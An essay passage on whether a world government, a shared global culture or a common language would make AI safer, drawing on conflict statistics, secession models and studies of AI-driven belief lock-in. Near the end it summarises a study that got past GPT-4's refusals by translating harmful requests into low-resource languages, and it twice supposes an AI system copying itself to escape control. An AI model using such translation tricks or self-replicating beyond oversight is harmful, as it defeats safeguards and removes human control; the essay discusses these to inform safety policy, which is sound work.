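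Ko and colleagues tested the link between invasions and unity using about 2,000 years of Chinese records. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of political unity in the long run. China suffered 2.5 attacks per decade on average. To separate cause from effect, they also used droughts and floods, which influenced when nomads attacked. This raised the estimate to 20 points, but they advise caution because bad weather could have affected Chinese unity in other ways.

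The evidence on whether unity made disasters worse is less certain. Official records show China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed in the third century, but many of the missing people were probably alive and uncounted. A modern estimate puts the population at 23 million late in that century. China was also more exposed to nomads than Europe, as well as more united, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the damage came from unity. A divided China might have suffered just as badly from the Mongols.

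A world state would have no nomads beyond its frontier, which removes the main cause of disaster in the model. It could still suffer rebellions and political collapse, which Ko and colleagues point out can also act as shocks. They suggest that repeated collapses interrupted Chinese innovation because premodern knowledge was largely in people's heads and died with them. This danger is smaller now that people can store copies of most knowledge in many places.

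### Whether division made Europe inventive

Koyama and Sng later worked with two other economists on a geographical explanation. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) uses a computer model of how states form across Eurasia, based on detailed maps of terrain and farmland. In the model, mountains and other barriers were enough on their own to produce a divided Europe and a united China. Differences in farmland, especially the large fertile region in northern China, could also produce this result without those barriers.

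The economic historian Philip Hoffman has objected to explanations based on mountains because, as Ko and colleagues report, he found that China is higher on average than Europe and that no natural barrier separates France from Germany. Average height is a crude measure, because what matters is whether mountains separate the most productive regions. In any case, aircraft and instant communication have made terrain and distance much less important, so the difficulty of holding an empire together in the year 800 is weak evidence about whether a world state could survive.

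In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division after Rome made modern economic growth possible. Competing rulers needed money and talent and had to bargain with merchants, towns and parliaments, and no ruler could suppress a new idea everywhere. Scheidel notes that the Roman Empire at its height ruled about four in five Europeans, and that no later state came close. He examines several moments when a new empire might have taken Rome's place, such as the reign of Charlemagne, and concludes that history would have had to change a great deal for one to succeed. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list him with Eric Jones and Joel Mokyr among the scholars who attribute Western Europe's economic rise to competition between states.

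Division alone cannot explain that rise. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before rapid growth began, and India was divided for long periods but did not industrialise first. Jones himself thought China came very close to industrialising in the fourteenth century. Scheidel's argument also depends on untestable judgements about events that never happened.

Even if Scheidel is right about how modern growth began, his account does not show whether growth would continue under a world government that inherited modern universities, companies and laboratories. Supporters of a world state might also welcome slower progress in AI, but a government that discouraged invention in general would slow research on AI safety too.

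### Civil war in place of war between countries

A world state would end war between countries by definition, but civil wars could still happen. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, by common estimates. The American Civil War shows that a federation with elections can also break down. Southern states began to secede after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860. He promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed, but they did not trust an increasingly powerful North to keep that promise. Fearon described this commitment problem between countries, and a common government did not solve it here because that government was what the southern states feared.

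The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the best-known count of modern conflicts, recorded 65 in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Thirteen were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths during the year. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023. The other 57 were between governments and rebel groups within a country (Bartlett, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, 2026).

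Conflicts within states were about seven times as common as conflicts between them, but the war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle-related deaths worldwide. Political union might therefore prevent more violence than the number of conflicts suggests.

Neither comparison can establish what would happen in a world state, because the categories depend on borders. If one government had ruled the world in 2025 and the same people had fought, all 65 conflicts would have been civil wars. Some conflicts are hard to classify even now. Bartlett's list of conflicts between states includes the American and British fight against Yemen's Houthis, but not the war between Israel and Hamas, which killed 14,400 people.

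A count of conflicts also gives a small insurgency the same weight as the war in Ukraine, and one country can appear several times. Rustad (2026) found in *Conflict trends* that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries. Myanmar and Israel each had five, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*.

It is also unclear how to turn the conflict counts into a risk. The world's roughly 195 countries form almost 19,000 pairs, but in most pairs the countries are too far apart or too weak to fight each other. Each country also has its own government that rebels might attack. Dividing the number of conflicts by the number of pairs or countries therefore doesn't give the chance of civil war under a single government with 8 billion citizens.

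Rebels in a world state would have no foreign governments to arm and shelter them, but there would also be no neutral countries to send peacekeepers or take in refugees. The risk of rebellion would depend largely on how the state had formed, since people annexed by force would have more reason to rebel than people who had voted to join.

The recent rise in wars between states does not by itself show that the world needs one dominant power. The Uppsala researchers wrote that the 2025 figures support claims of an end to the peace led by the United States. But one of them, Therese Pettersson, told Bartlett that the data cannot establish that particular American policies directly caused the increase, which began before the current administration.

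A civil war in a world state could also restart the AI race. Each side would want to capture the main data centres and any system for shutting down AI, so that it could disable its opponent's AI and keep its own running.

### How a modern world state would differ

Imperial China, Tokugawa Japan and Rome under the emperors were not democracies. A Ming emperor could end the treasure voyages without winning over voters. An elected world government would probably find it harder to stop a popular or profitable technology, but opponents of a mistaken ban could campaign to lift it.

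None of these states covered the world, and foreigners could reach all of them. Invaders destroyed several Chinese dynasties, but foreigners could also supply technology that a state had failed to develop. After 1868, Japan bought foreign machines, hired foreign engineers and industrialised within a few decades. A world state that wrongly abandoned a technology would have nobody to buy it from, and if it became a tyranny, there would be no outside rivals to weaken it.

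The old empires also had much less control over their people than a modern government could have. Orders could take weeks to arrive, and the Chinese state collected too little tax to watch every port and village. A world state with modern surveillance could enforce a ban far more thoroughly. It might prevent a disaster that the Ming or the shoguns could not have, but a mistaken ban could also do more harm.

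AI could also weaken the protection Europe gained from being divided. Separate states helped limit the damage from invasions because armies moved slowly and each state guarded its own part of the continent. An AI system that escaped human control could copy itself to computers in many countries within hours, before most governments knew anything was wrong.

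## What a shared global culture would change

A global culture would make it easier for a world government to write rules, because people would disagree less about religion, family life and how much power any government should have. Legislators could write a single set of AI rules that most people found reasonable. Rival developers might also fear each other's success less, and in the race model, lower enmity leads developers to take more care. The government would also need less force to keep order. Niebuhr's main worry about a world state without a common culture was that it would have to rely on force.

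But people who think alike also tend to make the same mistakes. A culture uniform enough to support one government might have few people who could tell if its approach to AI was wrong.

### How much agreement one government needs

The economists Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, explained the number of countries as a compromise. A large country can spread the cost of courts, an army and other public services over many taxpayers. But it also contains more people who dislike what its government does. A later version of their model, in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000), has a simple form if there is no danger of war:

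- The world is a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. A person's position stands both for where they live and for the kind of government they want.
- Each government costs K, however many people it serves.
- Each person loses g times their distance from their own government. If people's wishes became more alike, g would be smaller.

With N equal states, each state covers 1/N of the line and has its government in the middle. The average distance from a person to their government is then 1/(4N). The governments cost NK in total, and people lose g/(4N) through distance. The efficient number of states makes the sum of these two costs as small as possible. An extra state stops being worthwhile when K = g/(4N²), which gives

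N = √(g/4K)

If g = 16K, the efficient number of states is two. If a shared culture reduced g to a quarter of that, 4K, the efficient number would be one. A smaller reduction would be enough, because the number of states must be whole and a single state costs no more than two once g falls to 8K.

Voters might not choose the efficient number of states. Alesina and Spolaore assumed that a change of borders needs a majority in every country it affects, and found that the number of states settles at the whole number closest to √(g/2K). Suppose a world state votes on splitting in two, which would raise everyone's taxes by K. The average person would be only 1/8 closer to a government, but the half of the population nearest the ends of the line would be 1/4 closer. That half would therefore vote to split whenever g/4 was greater than K, without counting the loss to people near the old capital.

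| Cost of disagreement | Efficient number of states | Number that voters choose |
|---|---|---|
| g = 100K | 5 | 7 |
| g = 16K | 2 | 3 |
| g = 6K | 1 | 2 |
| g = 3K | 1 | 1 |

In this model, a world state is worth having when g is below 8K, but voters will keep it only if g is 4K or less. A dictator could hold the world together with much less agreement, since he could ignore the people at the ends of the line. Alesina and Spolaore therefore predicted that democratisation leads to secessions. So a shared culture matters more to a democratic world state than to a dictatorial one.

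The tendency towards too many states depends on the assumptions. *Country size and publicly provided goods* (Staal, 2006) found that countries need not be too small if the rules limit secession. *Globalization and Political Geography* (Etro, 2003) found that countries can even be too large when government services are a poor substitute for what people buy privately. Without real values for g and K, nobody can use the model to tell whether one state would be efficient today.

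A world state might try to keep dissatisfied regions from leaving by paying them, for example through lower taxes. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, points out that such regions would have to trust the government to go on paying after they had given up the chance to leave. Italy solved this problem for the German-speaking province of Bolzano by signing a treaty with Austria in 1971, under which disputes would go to the International Court of Justice. A world state would have no foreign country to sign such a treaty with, so a distant region would have to rely on the state's own courts.

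The government might instead try to make its citizens more alike. Spolaore notes that the Ottoman Empire, an autocracy, tolerated very different minorities. As countries became more democratic over the past two centuries, their governments often tried to give everyone the same language and culture through schooling, propaganda or repression. A shared culture that grew out of trade and travel would make a world state easier to govern, but imposing one would already be a step towards tyranny.

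A shared culture could also weaken the reasons for staying united. In the full version of the model, a meeting between citizens of different countries leads to conflict with probability p, and each has an amount e at stake. The number of states that voters choose is close to √((g − pe)/2K). It falls as pe rises, because people in a larger country meet fewer foreigners and pay less per person for defence. At g = 6K, voters would split the world in two if they expected peace, but keep it united if pe were 3K. If a global culture convinced people that separate countries would live in peace, they would have less reason to fear breaking up the world state.

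### Whether similar peoples fight less

The historical record gives reason to doubt the intuition that countries with similar cultures would be less hostile to each other. *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2013) examined 13,175 pairs of countries between 1816 and 2001. Of these pairs, 744 had been in a military conflict with each other at some point, and 275 had fought a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths.

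Spolaore and Wacziarg compared these conflicts with the genetic distance between each pair of populations, which indicates how long ago they had common ancestors. More than half of the pairs that had gone to war were in the most closely related quarter of all pairs. Only 10 were in the least related quarter, and seven of those involved South Africa, whose disputes were mainly between its white rulers and European powers.

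Related peoples often live near each other, and neighbours have more to fight about, so Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for shared borders, distance, access to the same sea, other geographic factors and colonial ties. The link between relatedness and conflict became much weaker but did not disappear. The table shows how much the probability of conflict falls when genetic distance rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between pairs.

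| Analysis | Fall in probability of conflict |
|---|---|
| No controls | 69% |
| Controls for geography and colonial ties | 24% |
| Same controls, adjusted using genetic distances between the populations of 1500 | 37% |
| Controls for geography and colonial ties, wars only | 21% |
| Year by year, with further controls including democracy and alliances | 9% |
| Year by year, 1953 to 2000 only, also controlling for military strength | 7% |

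A 24% fall means about 4.3% of pairs would ever have been in conflict instead of 5.6%. The yearly estimates are much smaller, so relatedness is at most one influence among many. The link was strong in Europe, but in Asia it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Among countries that share a border, there was some sign that the most closely related fought less, but there were few such pairs.

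Spolaore and Wacziarg's proposed explanation is that similar people want the same things. Two people with one chicken sandwich and one ham sandwich are more likely to quarrel if they both prefer ham. But if they share a television, similar tastes help them agree on what to watch. Wars between countries have mostly been over land, cities, natural resources and other things that, like the ham sandwich, only one side can have. In their model, at middling costs of war, two states that always want the same things fight over a prize half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if their wishes are unrelated.

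The final version, *War and Relatedness* (2016), adds that rulers have more to gain from conquering people who resemble their own subjects, because such people will disagree less with the government afterwards. A shared global culture would therefore make conquered countries easier to rule, and so make conquest more attractive to anyone trying to create a world state by force.

Genetic distance is a rough, indirect measure of culture, because parents pass on customs and beliefs as well as genes. Spolaore and Wacziarg used genes that natural selection does not affect, so their measure does not capture inherited aggression. They cite research by Desmet and colleagues, who found that genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 survey questions about values. But genetic distance does not reflect recent changes in belief. North and South Koreans have almost the same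 ancestors but very different institutions. If schools, films and AI systems spread one culture around the world within a generation, genetic distance would barely change.

Religion is a more direct measure of culture than genetic distance. Countries with more similar religions were also more likely to fight, even after Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for genetic distance. Similarity of language made no measurable difference.

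These results count against the idea that similarity alone brings peace, but they count less against the idea that a global culture with democracy and trade would. Two democracies were less likely to fight each other, an effect roughly as large as that of genetic distance. Countries that traded heavily with each other also fought less. The kind of similarity may therefore matter more than the amount. For example, a shared belief in elections may help two countries get on, but a shared ambition to lead the world in AI gives them a reason to race.

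Many disputes inside a world state would be over shared policies, such as which AI systems to allow, and people who want similar things should find those easier to settle. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite a study by Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, which found that division between language groups led to more civil conflict when the groups were fighting mainly over public policy. But regions would still compete for data centres, chips and tax revenue. Because civil conflicts can involve both policy and resources, Spolaore and Wacziarg would expect the evidence on ethnic division and civil war to be mixed, and it is.

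### Fewer experiments and shared blind spots

Countries with different values try different policies, and everyone can learn from the results. One country might ban AI companions for children while another allows them, and after ten years parents elsewhere could compare the two. A single government could still allow regions to run such experiments, but if every region shared the same culture, it might not occur to anyone to try the alternative.

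Shared assumptions would also weaken the protection that comes from asking several experts, such as the five independent judges whose majority vote cut the risk of releasing a dangerous AI system from 5% to 0.1%. Suppose that in half the cases all five judges repeat their culture's common opinion, which is also wrong 5% of the time. The majority will then approve a dangerous system in about 2.6% of cases, roughly 20 times as often as independent judges would. A world state could appoint judges from every continent and still gain little protection if they had all learned the same things about AI.

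People in a shared global culture might grow up regarding AI as a harmless tool. Few of them would look for signs that a system was pursuing its own goals, and those who did might struggle to get others to listen. A culture that feared all AI might make the opposite mistake and forbid systems that could cure diseases or find flaws in more dangerous systems. In a divided world, a country that did not share either mistake could show the others that they were wrong.

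### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks this loss of variety has already gone too far. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures. Most lived close to starvation and faced frequent disease and invasion, so a community that adopted harmful customs soon lost out to its neighbours. Today there are only a few large cultures, and because they are rich and seldom at war, they can survive for a very long time after adopting harmful norms. Their values about work, family and death are also changing much faster than those of earlier cultures did. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, and Rutt compares it to genetic mutation without natural selection.

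Hanson uses companies as smaller-scale evidence. He thinks a company's culture usually gets worse, even though its managers can fire almost anyone and could make a lot of money by keeping the culture healthy. Industries improve mainly because better companies replace worse ones. If the whole world had one culture and it got worse, there would be no other culture to replace it.

Hanson also doubts that the variety people celebrate today offers much protection. He borrows the term "boutique multiculturalism" from the literary scholar Stanley Fish to describe enjoying foreign food, clothes and holidays but not welcoming different values about family, gender or religion. A world state could preserve thousands of local festivals even if everyone in it held the same opinion about AI.

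A world government might stop harmful drift or make it permanent. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He hopes it would be far more competent than existing governments, and he thinks it might make a world government workable. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he admits he had overlooked the most worrying possibility, a world government that is very good at pursuing the wrong goals. If its goal were to last as long as possible and keep residents content, it could block every rival while its population slowly shrank towards extinction. An incompetent world government would be less dangerous because it would probably collapse first.

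He makes the same argument about governments in general in *Dangers of Competent Governance*. Weak governments left room for competition, which corrected bad customs. A stronger government could reverse the drift by directing society towards goals that help it survive, and he cannot think of a more promising remedy. But he expects many societies would use the power for something else. Advanced AI could produce the same mixture of competence and bad goals without futarchy, by giving officials much better predictions and far more capable staff.

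Hanson's argument has several weaknesses. Rutt, the programme's host, objected that the United States seems to have two evenly matched cultures. Hanson replied that they are balanced in elections but not in universities, the media or the law. Rutt also blamed the decline of companies on employees who put their own interests ahead of the company's. If he is right, better supervision could prevent much of the decline, and the decline of companies is weaker evidence of what happens to a whole civilisation. A reader of Hanson's blog doubted the premise that a world government is coming, because bodies such as the UN and the EU seem to be getting weaker.

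Customs that help a culture spread are not necessarily good. Hanson judges societies by whether they are adaptive in the biological sense. By that standard, a culture that enslaved its neighbours and had many children could be a success. The old process of selection also worked through famine, disease and conquest, which few people would want back. Societies can sometimes correct themselves without dying out, by keeping records, doing research and voting for change.

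Hanson does not measure how harmful recent changes have been. He says he has little confidence about any single change and only guesses that a thousand of them together are bad. His warning is more convincing as an argument that a world culture would need a deliberate way to find and correct its mistakes, because no competing culture would expose them.

### How language models make people more alike

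AI may be creating a more uniform culture without a world state. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few language models every week to write, look things up and ask for advice. Yalda Daryani, Morteza Dehghani and Zhivar Sourati reviewed studies in psychology, computer science and linguistics and found that language models tend to reflect Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives (USC Dornsife, *AI is changing more than your writing*). On moral questions, the models favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. Even when people write in languages other than English, the answers often use American or European examples.

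The review is an opinion piece that brings together other people's studies, so it does not establish how much anyone's values have changed. But it suggests that a global culture spread by AI would not be a fair mixture of existing ones. People whose traditions it left out might see AI rules based on that culture as foreign, which would undo one of the main benefits of a shared culture.

Dehghani warns of a feedback loop, in which people absorb what a model writes and developers then train the next model on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop would lead a whole population to a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number:

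- Each person makes observations of their own, which are imperfect but correct on average.
- The AI learns from what people believe, giving each person's belief a weight of λ₁.
- People learn from the AI, giving its answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means that they trust it as much as their own judgement.

The trouble is that people treat the AI's answer as new evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. Each time a belief passes from people to the AI and back, everyone counts the same evidence again and becomes more confident. The repeated evidence is multiplied on each round trip by

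(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is below 1, the repetition fades and people's own observations eventually lead them to the truth. If it is above 1, the repetition grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push it above 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at 0.9, and the groups moved towards the truth. At 1.1, all 15 settled on a false answer.

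Qiu and colleagues caution that the weights in the formula usually fall as a group grows, so the formula need not mean that a world of 8 billion people would almost certainly go wrong. An opinion poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. People also check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion.

They then tried the idea with opinions expressed in words, on contested topics from an online debating forum. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted, which knew only what those people had told it. The simulated people began in two opposing camps on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and after 200 rounds nearly all held the same view. Real people may change their minds less readily than a language model instructed to trust an authority.

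In WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. This fits a feedback loop, but a new version might also attract different users or encourage different tasks. In some cases variety increased over time, perhaps because people had learned to use the models for more things.

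Separate cultures would offer some protection against false beliefs that people acquire from AI. Two populations that relied on different AI systems might both become certain of something false, but probably not of the same thing. Their disagreement would show that at least one of them was wrong. If the whole world consulted one system, or several systems with the same training, there would be no such disagreement to warn people. The lack of warning would be especially serious if the false belief was that the system itself was safe.

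### Agreeing on a few rules

AI safety mostly needs a shared culture for agreement on a small number of rules. People with different religions and ideas about the family can all want to stop someone from using AI to make a pandemic virus. They can also agree that inspectors may enter large data centres, that developers must report serious accidents, and that a particular court can order a halt. If the race between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, the two sides could come to trust each other's restraint without sharing much else.

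In Alesina and Spolaore's model, each person has one government that decides everything, so every difference in values makes union less attractive. A world federation that decided only about war and dangerous AI would give people far less to disagree about. It could enforce safety rules everywhere and leave schools, religion, family law and most uses of AI to its members. In one of Spolaore's models, however, giving regions more power reduces their wish to secede only if they already have considerable power. In a highly centralised state, a little more autonomy can make them more likely to leave.

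People who agreed on the rules could still disagree about how to apply them. A poor region might accept more risk than a rich one from an AI system that was expected to provide cheap medicine, and both could be reasonable. Developers and regulators would also have to decide whose values an AI system should reflect when it gives advice. Daryani and her co-authors recommend training models on material from more cultures and having reviewers judge answers by several standards instead of one. A world state could require this of every large developer, and could pay for some models built from quite different sources.

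Even a short list of rules can contain a mistake that everyone shares, like the one behind the unexpectedly large Castle Bravo nuclear explosion. A world state could reduce this danger by giving each safety rule an expiry date and paying independent teams to argue against renewing it. Those teams would be most useful if they came from places where people still thought differently.

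## What a common language would change

People can share a language and still hold very different values, so a common language might help a world state work without making everyone think alike. Supporters of a common language have claimed that it would bring peace and that democracy depends on it. The evidence that it would bring peace is poor. The claim about democracy is stronger, but several democracies have managed without a common mother tongue.

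### Whether a common language brings peace

Ludwik Zamenhof grew up in Białystok, a town in the Russian Empire where Russians, Poles, Germans and Jews spoke four languages and disliked each other. In a letter reproduced in UC San Diego's *Esperanto* (2018), he wrote that life there would convince anyone that language was the main force dividing humanity. In 1887 he published Esperanto, an invented language with a very simple grammar. He wanted everyone to learn it as a second language, and thought it had to belong to no existing nation.

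The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who supported Esperanto, collected data to test whether a common language makes war less likely. His book *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* appeared in 1960, after his death. According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), his list contains 315 conflicts between about 1820 and 1950 that each killed roughly 300 people or more. He found no general sign that a common language did. Spanish speakers fought each other more than expected by chance, and Chinese speakers less.

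Richardson's test was crude, and because neighbours often share a language, geography could have hidden a real benefit. In *Identity and Conflict*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) controlled for distance, shared borders, trade, democracy, wealth, alliances and military power. They examined when pairs of countries began new military disputes between 1950 and 2001, counting anything from a threat to a war. Pairs with the same main language had about 50% higher odds of starting a dispute. If the usual chance were 0.5% a year, a shared language would raise it to nearly 0.8%.

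This conflicts with Spolaore and Wacziarg's longer study, where language had no measurable effect, but neither result supports Zamenhof. Gartzke and Gleditsch also think similar states have more to compete over. For example, the governments in Beijing and Taipei have both claimed to be the true China, and several Arab states have claimed to speak for all Arabs.

Evidence from civil conflict is more relevant to a world state, because all its language groups would live under one government. Language differences do seem to matter in civil conflict. *Language, Religion, and Ethnic Civil War* (Bormann, Cederman and Vogt, 2017) compared ethnic groups with the group that dominated their country's politics between 1946 and 2009. Armed conflict was more likely when the two groups spoke different languages than when they had different religions.

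In Sustainable Security's *Language, Religion, and Ethnic Civil Wars* (2016), the same researchers blame discrimination for these conflicts, not people's inability to understand each other. A government may refuse to teach children in their own language, or give the best jobs to people who speak the official one. Some families assimilate. Others become resentful, and their leaders can organise them through newspapers and books in their own language. Countries that share power between groups have much less internal conflict, whatever divides the groups.

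Guarnieri (2023), in *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, offers another explanation. She followed 265 ethnic groups in 44 African countries from 1961 to 2017 and measured how much each group's language differed from that of the group in power. When power changed hands, groups whose language differed more from the new rulers' than from the old rulers' became more likely to fight for control of the government, while groups whose language differed less did not. But she uses language as a stand-in for culture. Groups with very different languages also wanted different things from the government, such as better health care instead of better roads, and teaching them all the same language would not settle that disagreement.

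A world state that forced a common language on its people could therefore cause the kind of conflict it hoped to prevent. Offering one alongside local languages would avoid the main grievance, but would probably do little to promote peace.

### Whether democracy needs a common language

John Stuart Mill made the classic case that a common language helps sustain free government in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought free institutions were "next to impossible in a country made up of different nationalities", especially if they read and speak different languages, because representative government needs a united public opinion. People who read different newspapers and hear different speeches do not know what their fellow citizens believe or why, and each group fears the others more than it fears the government. The government can then stay in power by setting the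 groups against each other.

Mill also worried that a ruler could use troops from one nationality to hold down another, because soldiers shoot more readily at people they cannot understand. He saw soldiers' sympathy with the public as the last protection against despotism. A common language might strengthen this protection in a world state with human soldiers, but it would not restrain armed robots.

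The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of ordinary voters. "Democratic politics is politics in the vernacular", he writes, meaning the language people use at home. Educated people may be able to discuss a budget in a foreign language, but most citizens cannot do so comfortably, so a parliament that debates in a language only the educated speak well leaves everyone else out. Kymlicka's argument counts against both a world parliament of many peoples and making them all debate in English.

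Archibugi (2005), in *The Language of Democracy*, replies that democracy requires people to make an effort to understand each other. If a decision affects people who speak different languages, they need a way to make it together, with language as one more barrier to overcome. This argument is strong for AI, because a dangerous system could harm people who have no language in common. Bonotti (2013), in *Democratic debate among speakers of different European languages is not only possible*, adds that even if a democracy needs a common language, that language doesn't have to be anyone's mother tongue.

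In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English as a shared second language because it lets poor and powerless people organise across borders, as the rich already do. But native English speakers benefit without having to learn it. To make this fair, he argues that they should help pay for others to learn English, and that each region should be free to protect its own language in its schools and public life.

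His principle is that people should contribute in proportion to what they gain. Suppose 100 million people learn the language of 300 million others. Each learner can now talk to 300 million more people, and each native speaker to 100 million more. The total gain is the same for both groups, 100 million times 300 million new connections, so the native speakers should pay half the cost of the lessons. A world state could pay for language teaching everywhere out of general taxes.

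Switzerland is the usual counterexample to Mill, who acknowledged that the Swiss had a strong national feeling despite their different languages and religions. Swiss federal laws are equally binding in German, French and Italian, and members of parliament can speak their own language. But Switzerland is small and rich, and its cantons decide many of the matters that would otherwise divide the language groups.

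India is a harder test because of its size and poverty. Its 1950 constitution made Hindi the official language of the central government and allowed English for only 15 more years. As the deadline approached in 1965, deadly riots broke out in the Tamil-speaking south, where people feared losing government jobs to native Hindi speakers. Parliament then guaranteed that English could stay. India had also redrawn its states along language lines in 1956, so most people can deal with their state government in their own language. Only about one in ten Indians reported speaking English in the 2011 census, yet the country has held competitive national elections for most of its history. Sri Lanka made Sinhala its only official language in 1956, and the resulting Tamil grievances contributed to a civil war that began in 1983.

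The European Union is further evidence for Mill's view. It has 24 official languages, and its elections are still mostly about national politics, which voters follow through national media. Language is probably not the only reason, since Ireland and Britain have separate political debates despite sharing a language. The EU has also shown that ordinary people can deliberate through interpreters. In 2021 and 2022, it brought together 800 randomly chosen citizens from all its member states to discuss Europe's future, and they agreed on detailed recommendations.

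These cases suggest that a democratic world state could survive without a single mother tongue. It would need a language for its central institutions, as India needs English, and would have to let people use their own languages for most other purposes.

### What it would do for AI safety

Voters would struggle to judge a world government's AI policy in any language, because few people understand how the technology works. A common language would let them read the same test results and hear the same experts. A nurse in Peru could watch a hearing in Jakarta and tell whether a minister had avoided a question. But if she spoke the common language poorly, she might learn less from the hearing than from a good summary in Spanish. Kymlicka's objection is especially serious for AI policy, because the language of AI research is already English, and the people most at ease in it include the developers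 whom the public needs to question.

A common language would help inspectors more than voters. If a laboratory in Brazil found that an AI system had tried to copy itself, inspectors in Korea could find the report and look for the same behaviour that day. Leading AI researchers mostly read English already, so the largest gain might come from reports by technicians, factory workers and ordinary users. A common language would also help rival developers follow each other's progress, which can slow a race between them or speed it up.

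A shared language is not enough to prevent dangerous misunderstandings, as aviation shows. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 people died. The crew had told controllers in English that they were running out of fuel and needed priority, but they never used the word "emergency", which would have let them land at once. Since 2008, international rules have required pilots and controllers on international routes to prove that they speak English well enough. They also have to learn standard phrases. AI inspectors would similarly need agreed definitions of a serious incident, an escape or an order to halt, but they could have those without the rest of the world speaking their language.

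A single legal text would remove one source of loopholes. In 1969, the European Community let people on welfare buy cheap butter. The German version of the rule required them to show a coupon with their name on it, while other versions asked only for a coupon that could be matched to an individual. Erich Stauder, a German recipient, objected that revealing his name to a shopkeeper was humiliating. The European Court of Justice compared the versions and decided that the rule did not require a name.

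That dispute was about butter, and there was time to settle it in court. If one version of an AI law told developers to "shut down" a dangerous system and another told them to "suspend" it, a company might restart the system before any judge had ruled. Suppose a law has 500 clauses and each translation has a 0.1% chance of changing the meaning of any one clause. A single translation then has a 39% chance of containing at least one error, and 23 translations would contain 11 or 12 on average. A world state could avoid conflicts between versions by making one binding and treating the others as guides, but people who could not read the binding version would be at a disadvantage.

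AI systems also work better in some languages than in others. UN Geneva's *Mind your language* reports that 20% of the world's people speak English at home, but nearly half of the training data for major AI models is in English. Models are more likely to invent facts in languages they have seen little text in. Their safeguards can also be weaker in those languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu. GPT-4 almost always refused the requests in English, but it gave useful answers to 79% of them in at least one of the other languages.

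That model is long out of date, but developers still have more data and more testers for English than for Zulu, so rarer languages remain an obvious place to look for gaps in safeguards. A common language would not close these gaps as long as people could still type in another one. A world state could require developers to test their safeguards in every language a system can understand.

### Easier persuasion and faster leaks

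A common language helps people spread a message abroad, whatever their purpose. When the First World War began, the Esperanto movement already had address lists and contacts around the world. *Esperanto* (König, 2024) describes how German and French groups used them to send propaganda abroad. One German magazine told foreign readers that Germany treated its French prisoners well, and a French committee distributed a long list of German war crimes. The international Esperanto association used the same network to trace missing people and contact prisoners of war.

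A world leader who spoke the common language could address 8 billion people without an interpreter, and a censor would need to read only one language. Opponents could also reach the whole world, but only if the government let them publish. A common language would therefore make a free world state freer and a tyranny more effective. AI has already reduced the difference a common language would make, since it can write propaganda or search private messages for dissent in every major language.

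Dangerous knowledge would also spread more easily. A method for making a virus more infectious, published in the common language, could reach people who would otherwise need a translator. But most biology research is already in English, and anyone with the skill to do such work can probably read it or have a machine translate it. Limiting what scientists publish would reduce this danger much more than language barriers do.

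### Whether machine translation is enough

The difficulty of translation used to be a strong practical argument for a common language. With 24 official languages, the EU has 24 × 23 = 552 combinations to translate between. A world parliament with 249 languages would have 61,752. Human interpreters for rare combinations often work through a third language, which reduces the number of combinations but means that errors can occur in either of two translations.

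AI makes most of this work cheap. According to UN Geneva, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that Google Translate covered 249 languages, 60 of them African. Google had added more than 110 of the 249 the year before, and half a billion people speak those additions. The world has about 7,000 languages, but most have few speakers. Machine translation probably now provides most of what a common language would for reading foreign news, following a hearing or searching incident reports.

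AI has been weaker at informal and mixed speech. Joseph Nkalwo Ngoula, an adviser at the UN mission of La Francophonie, the organisation of French-speaking countries, told UN Geneva that he doubted a chatbot could cope with Camfranglais, which young Cameroonians make from French, English, Pidgin and local languages. He also complained that AI-written French was bland. These were one diplomat's impressions in 2025, and models have improved a lot since, but a politician's joke or veiled threat can still depend on things an outsider would miss.

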